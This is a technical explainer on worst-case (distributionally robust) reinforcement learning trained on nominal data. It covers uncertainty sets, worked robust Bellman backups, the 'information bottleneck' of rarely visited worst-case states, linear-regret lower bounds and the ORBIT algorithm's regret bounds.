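# Worst-case robust reinforcement learning from nominal data: the off-dynamics information bottleneck

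## What is worst-case robust reinforcement learning, and where do its data come from?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program (the learner, or agent) improves its decisions by acting in an environment and observing the rewards. Worst-case robust reinforcement learning, usually called distributionally robust reinforcement learning in the literature, is a variant for environments whose behaviour may change after training. The learner looks for the decision rule with the best worst-case performance across a range of environments centred on the training environment.

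The usual motive is the sim-to-real gap, where a rule that works in a simulator often works less well in the real world. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) lists friction lost to bad weather and drift in a population among the causes. Its lay summary gives the example of a self-driving car that trains in clear weather and then meets rain or snow. The car could be trained in all weathers, but the robust approach instead takes the clear-weather environment as a reference point, considers every environment within a stated distance of it, and maximises the worst result among them. The data still come only from clear weather, and they can be insufficient for this purpose.

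### States, actions and the uncertainty set

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a finite set of S states and a finite set of A actions. Each episode lasts H steps, where H is called the horizon. At step h the agent observes the state s, takes an action a and receives a reward rₕ(s, a) between 0 and 1. The next state s′ is drawn from the transition probabilities Pₕ(s′ | s, a), which do not depend on earlier states or actions. A policy π gives the probability of each action at each step and state. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, so it lies between 0 and H, and the value of a policy is its expected return. Some papers instead let the process run forever and multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, with γ below 1. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) then takes the place of H.

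An ordinary MDP has one transition law. A robust MDP has a set of them. At the centre lie the nominal dynamics P°, the transition probabilities of the training environment. The uncertainty set consists of all the transition dynamics within a distance ρ of P°, and ρ is its radius. The robust value of a policy π, starting from state s at step h, is

Vₕ(s) = min over P in the uncertainty set of E[ rₕ + … + r_H | sₕ = s, policy π, dynamics P ].

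The P that attains the minimum is the worst-case dynamics of that policy, and it may differ from one policy to another. The optimal robust policy is the one with the highest robust value. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describe the problem as a zero-sum game in which the decision maker commits to a policy and an adversary, "Nature", then picks the transitions. The policy earns at least its robust value on average if the real environment lies inside the set, but there is no guarantee if it lies outside. When ρ = 0, the problem is an ordinary MDP.

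*Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats both the standard version and a softer one, the regularised robust MDP. In the softer version, Nature may use any dynamics, but the objective it minimises includes a penalty of β times their distance from P°, which discourages large departures.

### Why the set is separate for each state and action

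Most work on learning robust policies assumes that the uncertainty set is rectangular. This means that each state, action and step has its own set Uₕ(s, a) of next-state distributions, and Nature may choose from each set independently of its choices from the others. The set is called rectangular because a rectangle likewise contains every pairing of an allowed x with an allowed y.

Without such an assumption, the problem becomes much harder. Grand-Clément gives an example in which one unknown number p governs the transitions out of two states. The most harmful value is p = 1 for one state and p = 0 for the other, but Nature must choose one value for both. Which value does more harm depends on how likely the agent is to start in each state, so no single policy is best for every starting distribution. For sets of arbitrary shape, the best policy may also need to remember the past, and even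 computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément proves this hardness result by encoding a well-known hard problem, deciding whether a graph has a route that visits every node once and returns to its start. Only the starting node gives a reward, so Nature tries to delay the return there as long as possible, and it achieves the longest conceivable delay exactly when such a route exists.

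Rectangularity removes these obstacles because Nature's choice at one state places no constraint on its choice at another. The minimisation over whole episodes breaks up into one small minimisation per state and action, and the learner can work backwards from the last step. The result is the robust Bellman equation, stated here for the optimal robust values:

Qₕ(s, a) = rₕ(s, a) + min over P in Uₕ(s, a) of Σ P(s′) Vₕ₊₁(s′),

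Vₕ(s) = max over a of Qₕ(s, a),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the value after step H is zero. Q is the robust value of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. The policy that takes a maximising action in every state is an optimal robust policy. One application of the first line is a backup, since it carries values back from step h + 1 to step h.

A rectangular set can make the policy more cautious than necessary, because its worst case can be worse than any real weather could produce. If rain makes every road slippery by the same amount, the set still includes dynamics in which each stretch of road is slippery by a different amount, whichever is worst for that stretch. A weaker condition, s-rectangularity, separates the states but lets the transitions for different actions in the same state depend on each other. The results on learning from nominal data mostly use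 the stronger (s, a) form.

### Three distances, and a backup worked by hand

The set also needs a distance. He and colleagues define the three standard ones through a single formula, the f-divergence of P from P°:

D(P, P°) = Σ P°(s′) f( P(s′) / P°(s′) ).

- Total variation (TV) has f(t) = ½|t − 1|. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences, which is the amount of probability one has to move to turn P° into P.
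- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence has f(t) = t ln t.
- Chi-squared (χ²) divergence has f(t) = (t − 1)².

Two details of how distance is defined affect comparisons between papers. First, *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025; later retitled *ORVIT*) omits the factor ½ from TV, so a radius of 0.4 in its formula is ρ = 0.2 here. Second, a distribution within a finite KL or χ² distance of P° cannot give positive probability to a next state that has probability zero under P°, but TV, defined simply as half the sum of absolute differences, allows this. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses that definition of TV so that its uncertainty set can contain transitions that never occur in training.

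The minimisation in the robust Bellman equation looks as if it required a search over all distributions in the set. Duality reduces it to a search over one number. For TV, in the compact form that Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give, the worst-case expectation of next-step values V equals

max over η of { E°[ min(V, η) ] − ρ (η − V_min) },

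where E° is the expectation under the nominal probabilities, V_min is the lowest value of any state, and η runs from V_min to the highest value.

This can never be too high. Capping all the values at η can only lower an expectation. The capped values span a range of η − V_min, so a shift of at most ρ in total variation changes their expectation by at most ρ times that range. Every η therefore gives a lower bound on the worst case. The best η makes the bound exact, and Lu and colleagues proved that this remains true when P reaches states that P° does not.

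Suppose a state has two actions, a and b, each with an immediate reward of 1, and three possible next states with robust values 8, 5 and 1. No state has a value below 1. Under the nominal dynamics, action a leads to the three states with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and action b with probabilities 0, 0.75 and 0.25. The expected next-step value is 4.1 for a and 4.0 for b, so an ordinary learner chooses a.

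Now let ρ = 0.2 in total variation. Nature may move 0.2 of probability, and it does most harm by taking it from the best states and putting it on the worst. For action a it removes all of the 0.1 on the state worth 8 and another 0.1 from the state worth 5. The probabilities become 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and the expectation is 3.0. The dual formula gives the same answer without constructing that distribution. Its expression is piecewise linear in η with corners at the three values, so it is enough to check those:

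- η = 1: every capped value is 1 and the penalty is zero, which gives 1.0.
- η = 5: the capped values 5, 5 and 1 have nominal mean 3.8, the penalty is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, and the result is 3.0.
- η = 8: the nominal mean is 4.1, the penalty is 0.2 × 7 = 1.4, and the result is 2.7.

The maximum is 3.0. For action b, the best choice is again η = 5, which gives 4.0 − 0.8 = 3.2. Adding the immediate reward gives robust values of 4.0 for a and 4.2 for b. The preference reverses because a's whole advantage was its small chance of reaching the best state, and Nature removes that probability first.

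KL and χ² have similar dual formulas. For χ², we maximise E°[min(V, η)] − √(ρ Var°[min(V, η)]) over η, where Var° is the nominal variance. For KL, we maximise −ν ln E°[exp(−V/ν)] − νρ over ν > 0. The table gives the results of all three formulas for the example.

| Set, with radius 0.2 | Worst-case probabilities of the states worth 8, 5 and 1 under action a | Worst-case next-step value of a | Worst-case next-step value of b |
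| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (nominal) | 0.100, 0.600, 0.300 | 4.10 | 4.00 |
| TV | 0, 0.500, 0.500 | 3.00 | 3.20 |
| KL | 0.026, 0.377, 0.597 | 2.69 | 2.81 |
| χ² | 0.021, 0.491, 0.488 | 3.11 | 3.23 |

The same number represents different amounts of caution in different distances, so we can't tell much from the rows about which set is stricter in general. All three sets reverse the choice, though, and the calculations use only nominal probabilities.

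That last fact makes robust learning from nominal data possible, because the learner can compute a worst-case expectation without sampling from the worst-case dynamics. But it needs both the probabilities and the values of the next states, which nominal data do not always provide.

### Where the data come from

Chen and colleagues organise the statistical theory of reinforcement learning around three ways of collecting data, and robust learning has inherited them.

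With a generative model, the learner can sample the next state from any state and action, any number of times. Exploration is not an issue because every state is directly accessible. Lu and colleagues distinguish this from a simulator in the everyday sense. A driving simulator that can only run from the start of a journey is a training environment, whereas a generative model would let the learner directly sample what happens after braking on a particular bend at a particular speed.

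In the offline setting, the learner has only a fixed dataset. A behaviour policy, which may be unknown, generated the data in the nominal environment. Guarantees in this setting depend on coverage, the assumption that the dataset contains enough transitions from the states that matter in deployment.

In online interaction, the learner plays K episodes in the training environment, without a simulator it can query at any state and action or a dataset collected in advance. Before episode k, it picks a policy πᵏ using the data it has so far, and afterwards it adds the new trajectory to that data. It gets information about a state only if its actions and the nominal transitions lead there.

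In all three settings, the samples follow P°, but the objective depends on the worst P in the uncertainty set. Learning under this mismatch is called off-dynamics learning. The mismatch is hardest to handle online, where the learner has the least control over which states appear in the data.

For online learning the usual measure of performance is robust regret,

Regret(K) = Σ from k = 1 to K of [ V*₁(s₁) − V₁ of πᵏ at s₁ ],

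where V*₁ is the optimal robust value at the first step and s₁ the starting state. Both terms are robust values. The reward that the learner actually collects in training does not enter, so a policy can do very well in every training episode and still add to the regret. Nor can the learner simply read off its regret, since it never plays under the worst-case dynamics.

Each episode adds at most H to the regret, so regret grows at most linearly in K. The policies get closer to the optimum on average exactly when regret grows more slowly than that. If regret is at most c√K for some constant c, a policy drawn at random from the K that the learner played has an expected gap of at most c/√K, so about c²/ε² episodes are enough to bring that gap down to ε.

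The other common measure is sample complexity, the amount of data an algorithm needs to produce a policy whose robust value is within ε of the best. Lu and colleagues count episodes, Ghosh and colleagues in the *ORVIT* paper count steps (K times H), and papers on generative models count individual draws. Two published bounds may therefore differ by a factor of H only because they use different units.

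### From known dynamics to online learning

Grand-Clément dates robust MDPs to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. The modern formulation comes from two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and the other by Nilim and El Ghaoui. Chen and colleagues credit both papers with the robust Bellman operator and the result that some deterministic policy is optimal from every state at once. Those papers studied planning, so they assumed the nominal dynamics were known exactly and the problem was computational.

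Research on learning robust policies from data came much later. According to He et al., researchers began in 2021 and 2022 to study how much data a robust policy requires, first with generative models and offline datasets. Two 2021 papers, one by Wang and Zou and the other by Badrinath and Kalathil, studied online learning but assumed access to a policy that already explores the environment well. Dong et al. claimed in 2022 that regret of order √K was achievable without such a policy, but Lu et al. and He et al. each reported essential flaws in the proof.

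Lu and colleagues describe their 2024 algorithm as the first provably sample-efficient one for robust learning from interaction. It handles TV uncertainty sets under the extra assumption that the lowest optimal robust value of any state is zero. Liu and Xu worked at about the same time on problems with linear structure. In 2025, He and colleagues, and Ghosh and colleagues in the *ORVIT* paper, studied KL and χ² sets.

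### A change at deployment, or an error of estimation

An uncertainty set can stand for two quite different things, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

The set can express doubt about the training environment itself, which is how Grand-Clément introduces it. Empirical transition frequencies are computed from a finite record, and each is given an interval whose width depends on the number of observations. If the set contains the true transition law with probability 95 per cent, then with at least that probability the robust policy earns no less than its computed worst-case return. As the record grows, the intervals narrow and the robust policy approaches the ordinary optimal one. Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, build a method on the same kind of uncertainty. They judge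 each action by a quantile of the learner's current beliefs about the transitions, and the resulting caution fades in proportion to 1/√N after N observations. They aim to find the best policy for the true environment, so the learner needs caution early but should later give it up.

The set can also represent a change between training and deployment, in which case its radius ρ need not shrink as training data accumulate. Lu and colleagues apply their method to a warehouse that learns to order stock under one pattern of demand and may later face another. A longer record of past demand improves the estimate of P° but does not change ρ, so even a learner that knows P° exactly must prepare for the whole set. The results on nominal data apply to this fixed-radius problem.

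Both kinds of uncertainty appear in online robust algorithms. ORBIT, the algorithm of He and colleagues, computes a robust backup with a fixed ρ and then adds a bonus proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to the state-action pair. The bonus encourages the learner to try unfamiliar actions and fades with experience, while the pessimism in the backup remains. Ghosh and colleagues distinguish this setting from corruption-robust learning, in which someone may have tampered with the training data. Here the data are untampered samples from an environment that may later change.

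### The phrase "information bottleneck"

Papers on online robust learning use several names for the lack of nominal data about states that matter in the worst case. Lu and colleagues write of the "curse of support shift", which in its strict form means that worst-case dynamics reach states that nominal dynamics never reach. He and colleagues call the general problem an "information deficit". Ghosh and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on function approximation, use "information bottlenecks" for transitions that are critical under the worst-case model but rare or absent in nominal exploration. Their conference slides, *Online Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026), list "information bottleneck" among the key challenges of off-dynamics learning and cite Lu's and He's papers for it.

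The information bottleneck in robust learning is a shortage of data. In most of machine learning, the phrase refers instead to a compression principle that designers apply deliberately: a system should keep only as much information about its input as the task requires. The two meanings are easy to confuse because Lu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied the compression principle to policies that face new dynamics. They put a noisy encoder between the state and the policy and limited the mutual information between the state and its encoded version. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, they trained with pole lengths from 0.45 to 0.55 and push forces from 7 to 13. The compressed policy still scored above 195 out of 200 with poles as long as 6.8 and forces as high as 160.

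*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Information Bottleneck for Uncertainty-Aware DRAM Equalization* (2026), which concerns signals in memory chips, combines an encoder that compresses its input with an objective that focuses on the worst tenth of outcomes. The "information bottleneck" in its title refers to the compression.

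## Why do training data miss the states that decide worst-case performance?

A robust policy has to act well in states that the learner may rarely or never enter during training. The amount of data the learner collects in a state depends on how often the nominal dynamics lead there, but the effect of a mistake in that state on worst-case performance depends on how often the worst-case dynamics lead there. These two frequencies are the same in ordinary reinforcement learning but can differ greatly in robust learning.

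### What a robust backup requires

The dual formula for TV contains only nominal expectations. To estimate them for an action a in a state s, the learner must have taken a in s many times, because without further structure in the problem, transitions from other states give no information about this one. The learner also needs the values of the possible next states, and each of those comes from its own backup, which needs samples at that next state. V_min is the hardest term to estimate because it is the lowest value of any state, including states that never follow s in training. A learner can therefore know the nominal transitions out of s almost exactly and still be unable to compute the robust value of s.

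The policy and the nominal dynamics determine where samples accumulate. Let d be the probability that the policy reaches a given state at a given step under the nominal dynamics. In K episodes, the learner visits that state at that step about Kd times, and its estimation error there shrinks roughly as 1/√(Kd).

In an ordinary MDP, d also measures how much the state matters. If a policy makes a single mistake, in that state, and the mistake reduces the return from there onwards by c, the policy's expected return falls by d × c. Suppose d is one in a million and c is one unit of reward. After 10,000 episodes the learner almost certainly has no data on the state, but the mistake lowers its expected return by only a millionth of a unit.

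In a robust MDP, the loss from a wrong choice is weighted by how often the optimal robust policy would reach that state under its own worst-case dynamics. Lu and colleagues prove that a policy's shortfall in robust value is at least the sum of these weighted losses. If Nature can raise the probability of reaching a state from one in a million to one in ten, a mistake there with a loss of 1 adds 0.1 to the sum, and the learner still has no data from that state. He and colleagues describe this difficulty using the supremal visitation ratio, C_vr, which is the largest factor by which Nature can raise the probability of visiting a state.

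Training data also miss these states because the worst-case dynamics shift probability towards states of low value, which a policy that does well in training mostly avoids. The learner can sometimes collect the missing data by visiting such states on purpose, if some bad episodes are acceptable. For example, a car can brake hard on gravel to collect data on how it behaves in a skid. The problem is more serious when no action in training leads to the state, because the learner then can't collect the data at all.

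### Two environments that generate identical data

Lu and colleagues isolate that case in an example with two states, good and bad, and two actions, 0 and 1. An episode has three steps and starts in the good state. Each step earns a reward of 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad state. Under the nominal dynamics, an agent in the good state stays there whichever action it takes. From the bad state, one action leads to the good state with probability p, and the other with a smaller probability q.

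The example consists of two such environments that differ only in which action is better in the bad state. It is action 0 in environment 0 and action 1 in environment 1. Each environment has a TV uncertainty set whose radius ρ is at most q. The good state is like a car under control, and the bad state is like a skid in which the driver can turn the wheel either way. The training road is so dry that the car never skids.

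With ρ = 0.1, Nature may move 0.1 of probability at each transition. For p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, backward induction gives the robust values.

- **Step 3.** No transition follows, so each state is worth its reward: 1 for good and 0 for bad.
- **Step 2, good state.** The reward is 1. The agent would certainly stay in the good state under the nominal dynamics, but Nature diverts 0.1 to the bad state. The value is 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.9 for both actions.
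- **Step 2, bad state.** The reward is 0. The right action reaches the good state with nominal probability 0.9, which Nature cuts to 0.8, so its value is 0.8. The wrong action has nominal probability 0.5, which Nature cuts to 0.4, so its value is 0.4.
- **Step 1, good state.** The reward is 1, and Nature again diverts 0.1 to the bad state. A policy that would take the right action there has the value 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 2.79. A policy that would take the wrong one has the value 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 2.75.

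The difference is 0.04, which equals ρ(p − q), the probability that Nature sends the agent to the bad state at step 2 times the advantage of the right action there. No other decision affects the result, because both actions have the same effect in the good state and actions at step 3 come too late to matter.

The dual formula shows where the missing information enters. From the good state at step 1, the only nominal next state is the good one, worth 1.9. The expectation of min(V, η) is therefore η itself for any η up to 1.9. The best choice is η = 1.9, and the worst-case next-step value is

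1.9 − 0.1 × (1.9 − V_min) = 1.71 + 0.1 × V_min.

Here V_min is the value of the bad state at step 2, which is 0.8 or 0.4 depending on what the policy does there. The learner can find every other number in this expression from its training episodes.

Those episodes are always the same except for the learner's own actions. In both environments, the agent visits the good state three times, collects a reward of 1 each time, and finishes with a return of 3. Any rule for turning past data into a policy, even a randomized one, therefore produces the same distribution of policies in environment 0 as in environment 1.

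Let x be the average probability, in some episode, that the learner's policy assigns to action 0 in the bad state at step 2. The expected loss of robust value in that episode is

- 0.04 × (1 − x) in environment 0, where action 1 is wrong;
- 0.04 × x in environment 1, where action 0 is wrong.

The two losses add up to 0.04 per episode, so the expected regrets over K episodes add up to 0.04K. The expected regret is therefore at least 0.02K, or ρ(p − q)K/2 in symbols, in at least one of the two environments. The bound is tight for this pair, because a learner that plans to toss a coin in the bad state loses exactly 0.02 per episode in both environments.

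With more actions, the loss is closer to the full 0.04. If the bad state had ten actions, one right and nine equally wrong, the same averaging over ten environments would give a loss of at least 0.04 × 9/10 = 0.036 per episode in one of them.

### Why exploration does not help

The argument holds however the learner explores. It holds even if the learner knows the rewards and the values of p, q and ρ. Such a learner lacks one bit of information, which environment it is in, and could learn this only by acting in the bad state.

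Exploration methods steer the learner towards states and actions it knows little about. In a typical hard exploration problem, a particular sequence of actions leads to the rare state, and a learner that plans its exploration can find that sequence, but the two-state example has no such sequence.

In ORBIT, the algorithm of He and colleagues, the bonus for an unvisited state-action pair is so large that the algorithm caps the estimated value at the highest return still possible, which is 2 at step 2. Both actions in the bad state therefore start with an estimate of 2. These estimates are as optimistic as possible, but they cannot lead the learner to the bad state, so it collects no data there. Both estimates stay at 2 in every later episode, and the policy in the bad state depends only on how the program breaks ties.

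The obstacle is one of access, since a generative model would let the learner sample the bad state directly.

### How fast the regret grows

Lu and colleagues extend this three-step example to long episodes by placing H copies one after another, which gives a horizon of 3H. At the first step of each copy, the bad state also earns a reward of 1 and leads to the good state with certainty under the nominal dynamics. The state in which the previous copy ended then doesn't matter, so the losses of the copies add up. With the numbers above, ten copies make a 30-step episode with a total loss of at least 0.2.

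Their general theorem is that two robust MDPs exist such that every learning algorithm has expected robust regret of at least order ρHK in at least one of them. That regret grows at least linearly in K, so the average gap to the best robust policy does not shrink to zero.

Robustness by itself does not produce this linear growth. The appendix to *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) gives a lower bound for a game with one state and one step, so Nature has no unseen state to exploit. The problem reduces to an ordinary bandit, in which the learner repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards, and the classic lower bound for bandits grows only as √K.

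The theorem concerns the rate of growth, and the loss per episode can be small. In the worked example, the loss is 0.02, about 0.7 per cent of the best robust value of 2.79. Other choices of p, q and ρ make it larger, but the loss, ρ(p − q)/2, stays below 1/8 because ρ is at most q and p is below 1. It approaches that limit when ρ and q are both 0.5 and p is almost 1. The best robust value is then about 2, so a learner that guesses loses about 6 per cent of it. The theorem rules out an algorithm that succeeds on all robust problems, but it does not imply that most of them are like this one.

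### A bad state that is almost out of reach

The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes it gives positive probability. From the good state, the nominal support contains only the good state, while the worst-case support also contains the bad state. This is support shift in its strict form, and whether it occurs depends on the definition of the uncertainty set. Lu and colleagues note that earlier work on learning with TV sets allowed only distributions that give zero probability to outcomes that are impossible under P°. Under that restriction, Nature could not change the transition from the good state, so every policy would have a robust value of 3 and the bad state would be irrelevant.

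The difficulty remains even when Nature can use only transitions that are possible under the nominal dynamics. Lu and colleagues show this with a variant in which the good state leads to the bad state with probability 2^(−H) under the nominal dynamics. Each state can now lead to either state, so the supports agree, and even the restricted definition lets Nature send 0.1 of probability to the bad state. But the learner needs exponentially many episodes in H to learn anything about the bad state.

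With H = 30, the probability of falling into the bad state is about one in a billion per transition. An episode has 29 transitions, so the first visit takes about 37 million episodes on average. If Nature diverts ρ = 0.1 of the probability to the bad state at each transition, about 95 per cent of episodes visit it. This diversion multiplies the probability per transition by 1 + ρ2^H, or roughly 107 million.

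Unlike in the original example, the learner in this variant will eventually see the bad state, so its regret need not stay linear forever, but it does stay linear for a very long time. After K = 2^H/(2H) episodes, the probability that the learner has ever left the good state is at most K × H × 2^(−H) = 1/2. If it has not left, its data are the same in both environments and the earlier argument applies. Its expected regret is therefore still at least ρ(p − q)K/4 in one of them. For H = 30, K is about 18 million episodes.

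Requiring every transition to have positive nominal probability is thus too weak a condition to make robust learning practical. It still allows nominal probabilities to be very small, and the amount of data a learner needs depends on how small they are compared with the worst-case ones.

### The disputed square-root bound

Dong et al. claimed a square-root regret bound in *Online Policy Optimization for Robust MDP* (2022), but the bound relies on the assumption that the nominal transitions can reach every state. In a version published at the conference Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, *Online Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process* (2024), Dong, Li and colleagues still describe their analysis as establishing the first regret bound for online robust MDPs.

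Lu and colleagues report that the proof misuses its own Lemma 12 and that the claimed regret is therefore invalid. Citing the 2024 version, He and colleagues separately found what they call essential flaws in the proofs of Lemmas A.2 and C.5, and they also conclude that the results do not hold.

The usual proof of a square-root bound counts visits, and it does not carry over to robust regret. After n visits to a state-action pair, the estimation error is about 1/√n. If the learner pays this error at each visit, the total over N visits is

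1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√N ≤ 2√N,

which is where the square root comes from. The bound works because every visit that adds a term to the sum also raises the count, so the next term is smaller. Errors in robust value, however, accumulate along trajectories that follow the worst-case dynamics, while the counts rise only when the learner visits a pair under the nominal ones.

In the two-state example, the worst-case dynamics reach the bad state at step 2 with probability 0.1 in every episode. The visit count there stays at zero, and algorithms conventionally set the error term to 1 when the count is zero. The error terms therefore never shrink, and their expected sum over K episodes is 0.1K instead of order √K. The full-support assumption excludes the original form of this example.

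The 2^(−H) variant suggests that the flawed proof's conclusion is probably false too. The variant satisfies the full-support assumption, but its regret is still growing linearly after 2^(H)/(2H) episodes. So no bound of the form c√K can hold for all such environments if c grows only polynomially with the horizon and the numbers of states and actions. Repairing the sum requires converting worst-case visits into nominal visits. The conversion factor is the ratio of their probabilities, which is exponential in H in the variant.

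## How many training episodes does the gap cost?

He and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on robust regret in terms of the supremal visitation ratio, C_vr. Together the bounds imply that, on the hardest problems, the number of episodes a learner needs grows in proportion to C_vr.

### The supremal visitation ratio

For a policy π, let dₕ(s) be the probability of being in state s at step h under the nominal dynamics, and let qₕ(s) be the same probability under that policy's own worst-case dynamics. These probabilities are called visitation measures. The supremal visitation ratio is

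C_vr = sup over π, h and s of qₕ(s) / dₕ(s).

The ratio is never below 1, because every episode begins in the starting state under both dynamics. It equals 1 when ρ = 0, since the uncertainty set then contains only the nominal dynamics and q = d everywhere. Increasing the radius ρ lets Nature shift more probability, so C_vr generally rises.

The number of episodes also depends on how rare the harmful transitions are in training. Suppose a transition to a bad state has nominal probability p, and a total variation (TV) uncertainty set allows that probability to rise by ρ. The ratio of worst-case to nominal probability is then (p + ρ)/p = 1 + ρ/p, which is 11 for p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1. Ratios multiply along a path, so if a car leaves the road only after two such transitions in a row, the ratio is 121.

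In the two-state example of Lu and colleagues, the bad state at step 2 has d = 0 and q = 0.1, so C_vr is infinite. In the 2^(−H) variant with H = 30, C_vr is at least 107 million. Both examples are excluded by the assumption in He and colleagues that C_vr is at most polynomial in H, S and A.

A finite C_vr rules out support shift, which is a severe restriction for TV sets that let Nature create new transitions. On a grid, an agent can reach only neighbouring cells in one step under the nominal dynamics, but Nature may put probability ρ on any cell. If the worst cell is two or more moves from the start, its nominal probability at step 2 is zero and its worst-case probability is ρ, so C_vr is infinite. Assuming a finite C_vr is more realistic if Nature may only reweight transitions that occur in training.

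C_vr can also exaggerate the difficulty, because it is a maximum over all states, including states where the choice of action doesn't matter. If both actions had the same effect in the bad state of the two-state example, C_vr would still be infinite, but the learner would have nothing to learn there. A moderate C_vr is therefore sufficient for efficient learning but not necessary.

### How ORBIT works

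ORBIT (Online Robust Bellman Iteration) tracks the number of visits, n, to each combination of step, state and action, and repeats the same cycle in every episode.

1. **Estimate the nominal dynamics.** The estimated probability of a next state is the fraction of past visits that led there. The estimated reward is the average of the rewards observed.
2. **Apply the robust backup.** Working backwards from step H, ORBIT evaluates the dual formula with these estimated probabilities. For TV, it takes V_min to be the lowest of its current value estimates.
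3. **Add an exploration bonus.** ORBIT adds the bonus given below and caps the sum at H − h + 1, the highest return still possible.
4. **Act greedily.** In each state the policy takes the action with the highest estimate. ORBIT plays one episode with this policy in the training environment and updates the counts.

For TV sets the bonus is

b = 2HS √(2L/n) + 1/K, with L = ln(12SAH²K²/δ),

where δ is the probability of failure that the user accepts, and n counts as 1 if there have been no visits. This is large enough to cover the error in the estimated reward and in the estimated worst-case expectation. With high probability, the estimates are therefore never below the true optimal robust values. An action that looks bad under this rule really is bad, while one that looks good is either good or unfamiliar, and trying it settles which.

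The TV version needs ρ as an input but not C_vr, so a user can run it without knowing how hard the problem is. The KL version also needs C_MP, a lower bound on every positive nominal transition probability, because its bonus contains 1/C_MP.

### The regret bound

For a TV set, He and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the robust regret of ORBIT is at most of order

C_vr S²AH² + √C_vr · S^(3/2) A^(1/2) H² √K,

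up to logarithmic factors. The first term does not depend on K, apart from logarithms, and the second overtakes it once K exceeds C_vr SA. The table also gives the corresponding sample complexities.

| Set | Regret, up to logarithmic factors | Episodes for an average gap of ε |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TV | C_vr S²AH² + √(C_vr S³AH⁴K) | C_vr S³AH⁴/ε² |
| KL | F × [C_vr SAH + √(C_vr SAH²K)], where F = 1 + H√S/(ρC_MP) | F² C_vr SAH²/ε² |
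| χ² | (1 + √ρ) × the TV bound | (1 + √ρ)² × the TV number |

In all three rows, the number of episodes is proportional to C_vr, so if the critical state is ten times rarer in training but has the same worst-case probability, the problem needs about ten times as many episodes. The radius ρ does not appear in the TV bound, but a larger radius still raises the bound by increasing C_vr.

The KL bound has a smaller power of S but a large extra factor, F. With H = 10, S = 20, ρ = 0.1 and C_MP = 0.01, F is about 45,000. F also grows without limit as ρ approaches zero, even though the problem then becomes an ordinary MDP. Since the problem gets no harder, that growth must come from the algorithm and its analysis.

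### Where the square root of C_vr comes from

The proof starts from optimism, meaning that ORBIT's estimate for the starting state is at least the optimal robust value. The loss in an episode is therefore at most that estimate minus the true robust value of the policy ORBIT played.

At any step, this difference is at most two bonuses plus the expected difference at the next step. The expectation follows the worst-case dynamics of the policy played, because Nature's minimum for the estimated values cannot exceed the result of those particular dynamics. Repeating the argument from step 1 to step H gives

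loss in episode k ≤ Σ over h, s, a of qₕ(s, a) × 2bₕ(s, a),

where qₕ(s, a) is the worst-case probability of being in s at step h and taking a. The bonus is roughly HS/√n, and n grows only with nominal visits. Up to constants and logarithms, the regret is therefore HS times the sum of q/√n over all episodes, steps, states and actions.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality splits that sum into two parts:

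Σ q/√n = Σ √q · √(q/n) ≤ √(Σ q) · √(Σ q/n).

- Σ q is the expected number of steps under the worst-case dynamics. Each episode has H steps, so it equals HK, however large C_vr is.
- Σ q/n is at most C_vr Σ d/n, since q is at most C_vr times d. The policy chooses actions in the same way under both dynamics, so the ratio for a state also holds for each action in it. The count n roughly tracks the sum of the earlier d's, so for each combination of step, state and action, the sum of d/n over episodes grows only like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is logarithmic in K. There are SAH combinations, so the total is about C_vr SAH.

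The product is √(HK × C_vr SAH) = H√(C_vr SAK), and multiplying it by HS gives the second term of the regret bound. Using the inequality before replacing q with C_vr d leaves a factor of only √C_vr, because the total number of worst-case visits cannot exceed HK. Making the replacement first would have put the full C_vr in front of √K.

Combinations with very few expected visits need separate treatment because their counts are still unreliable. Before leaving this group, each one accumulates only a logarithmic number of expected nominal visits and at most C_vr times as many worst-case visits. These visits produce the term C_vr S²AH².

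A single rare state shows the same scaling. Suppose the learner reaches it with probability d = 0.0001 per episode under the nominal dynamics and q = 0.1 under the worst-case dynamics, a ratio of 1,000. After a million training episodes, the learner has visited the state about 100 times, and its estimation error there is about 0.1. The resulting loss under the worst-case dynamics is about 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 per episode. Over K episodes, the cumulative loss is the sum of q/√(kd) for k = 1 to K, or about 2q√(K/d) = 2√(q × 1,000 × K). Because q is at most 1, this never exceeds 2√(C_vr K).

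### The lower bound and its hard instances

He and colleagues also prove that every learning algorithm has expected regret at least of order √(C_vr K) on some robust MDP. Their construction has two steps and three states. From the start state, every action leads to a rare state with nominal probability p and otherwise to a safe state worth 1. Rewards in the rare state are noisy, with a mean that depends on the action but is always below 1. In the worst case, the rare state's probability therefore rises to some p̃, and C_vr = p̃/p.

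The proof compares two environments. In the first, one action in the rare state has mean reward Δ and the others have mean zero. The second is identical except that one of the zero-mean actions, the one the learner tries least often, has mean 2Δ. The learner reaches the rare state about Kp times, so it tries that action at most about Kp/(A − 1) times. It needs on the order of 1/Δ² tries to detect the difference.

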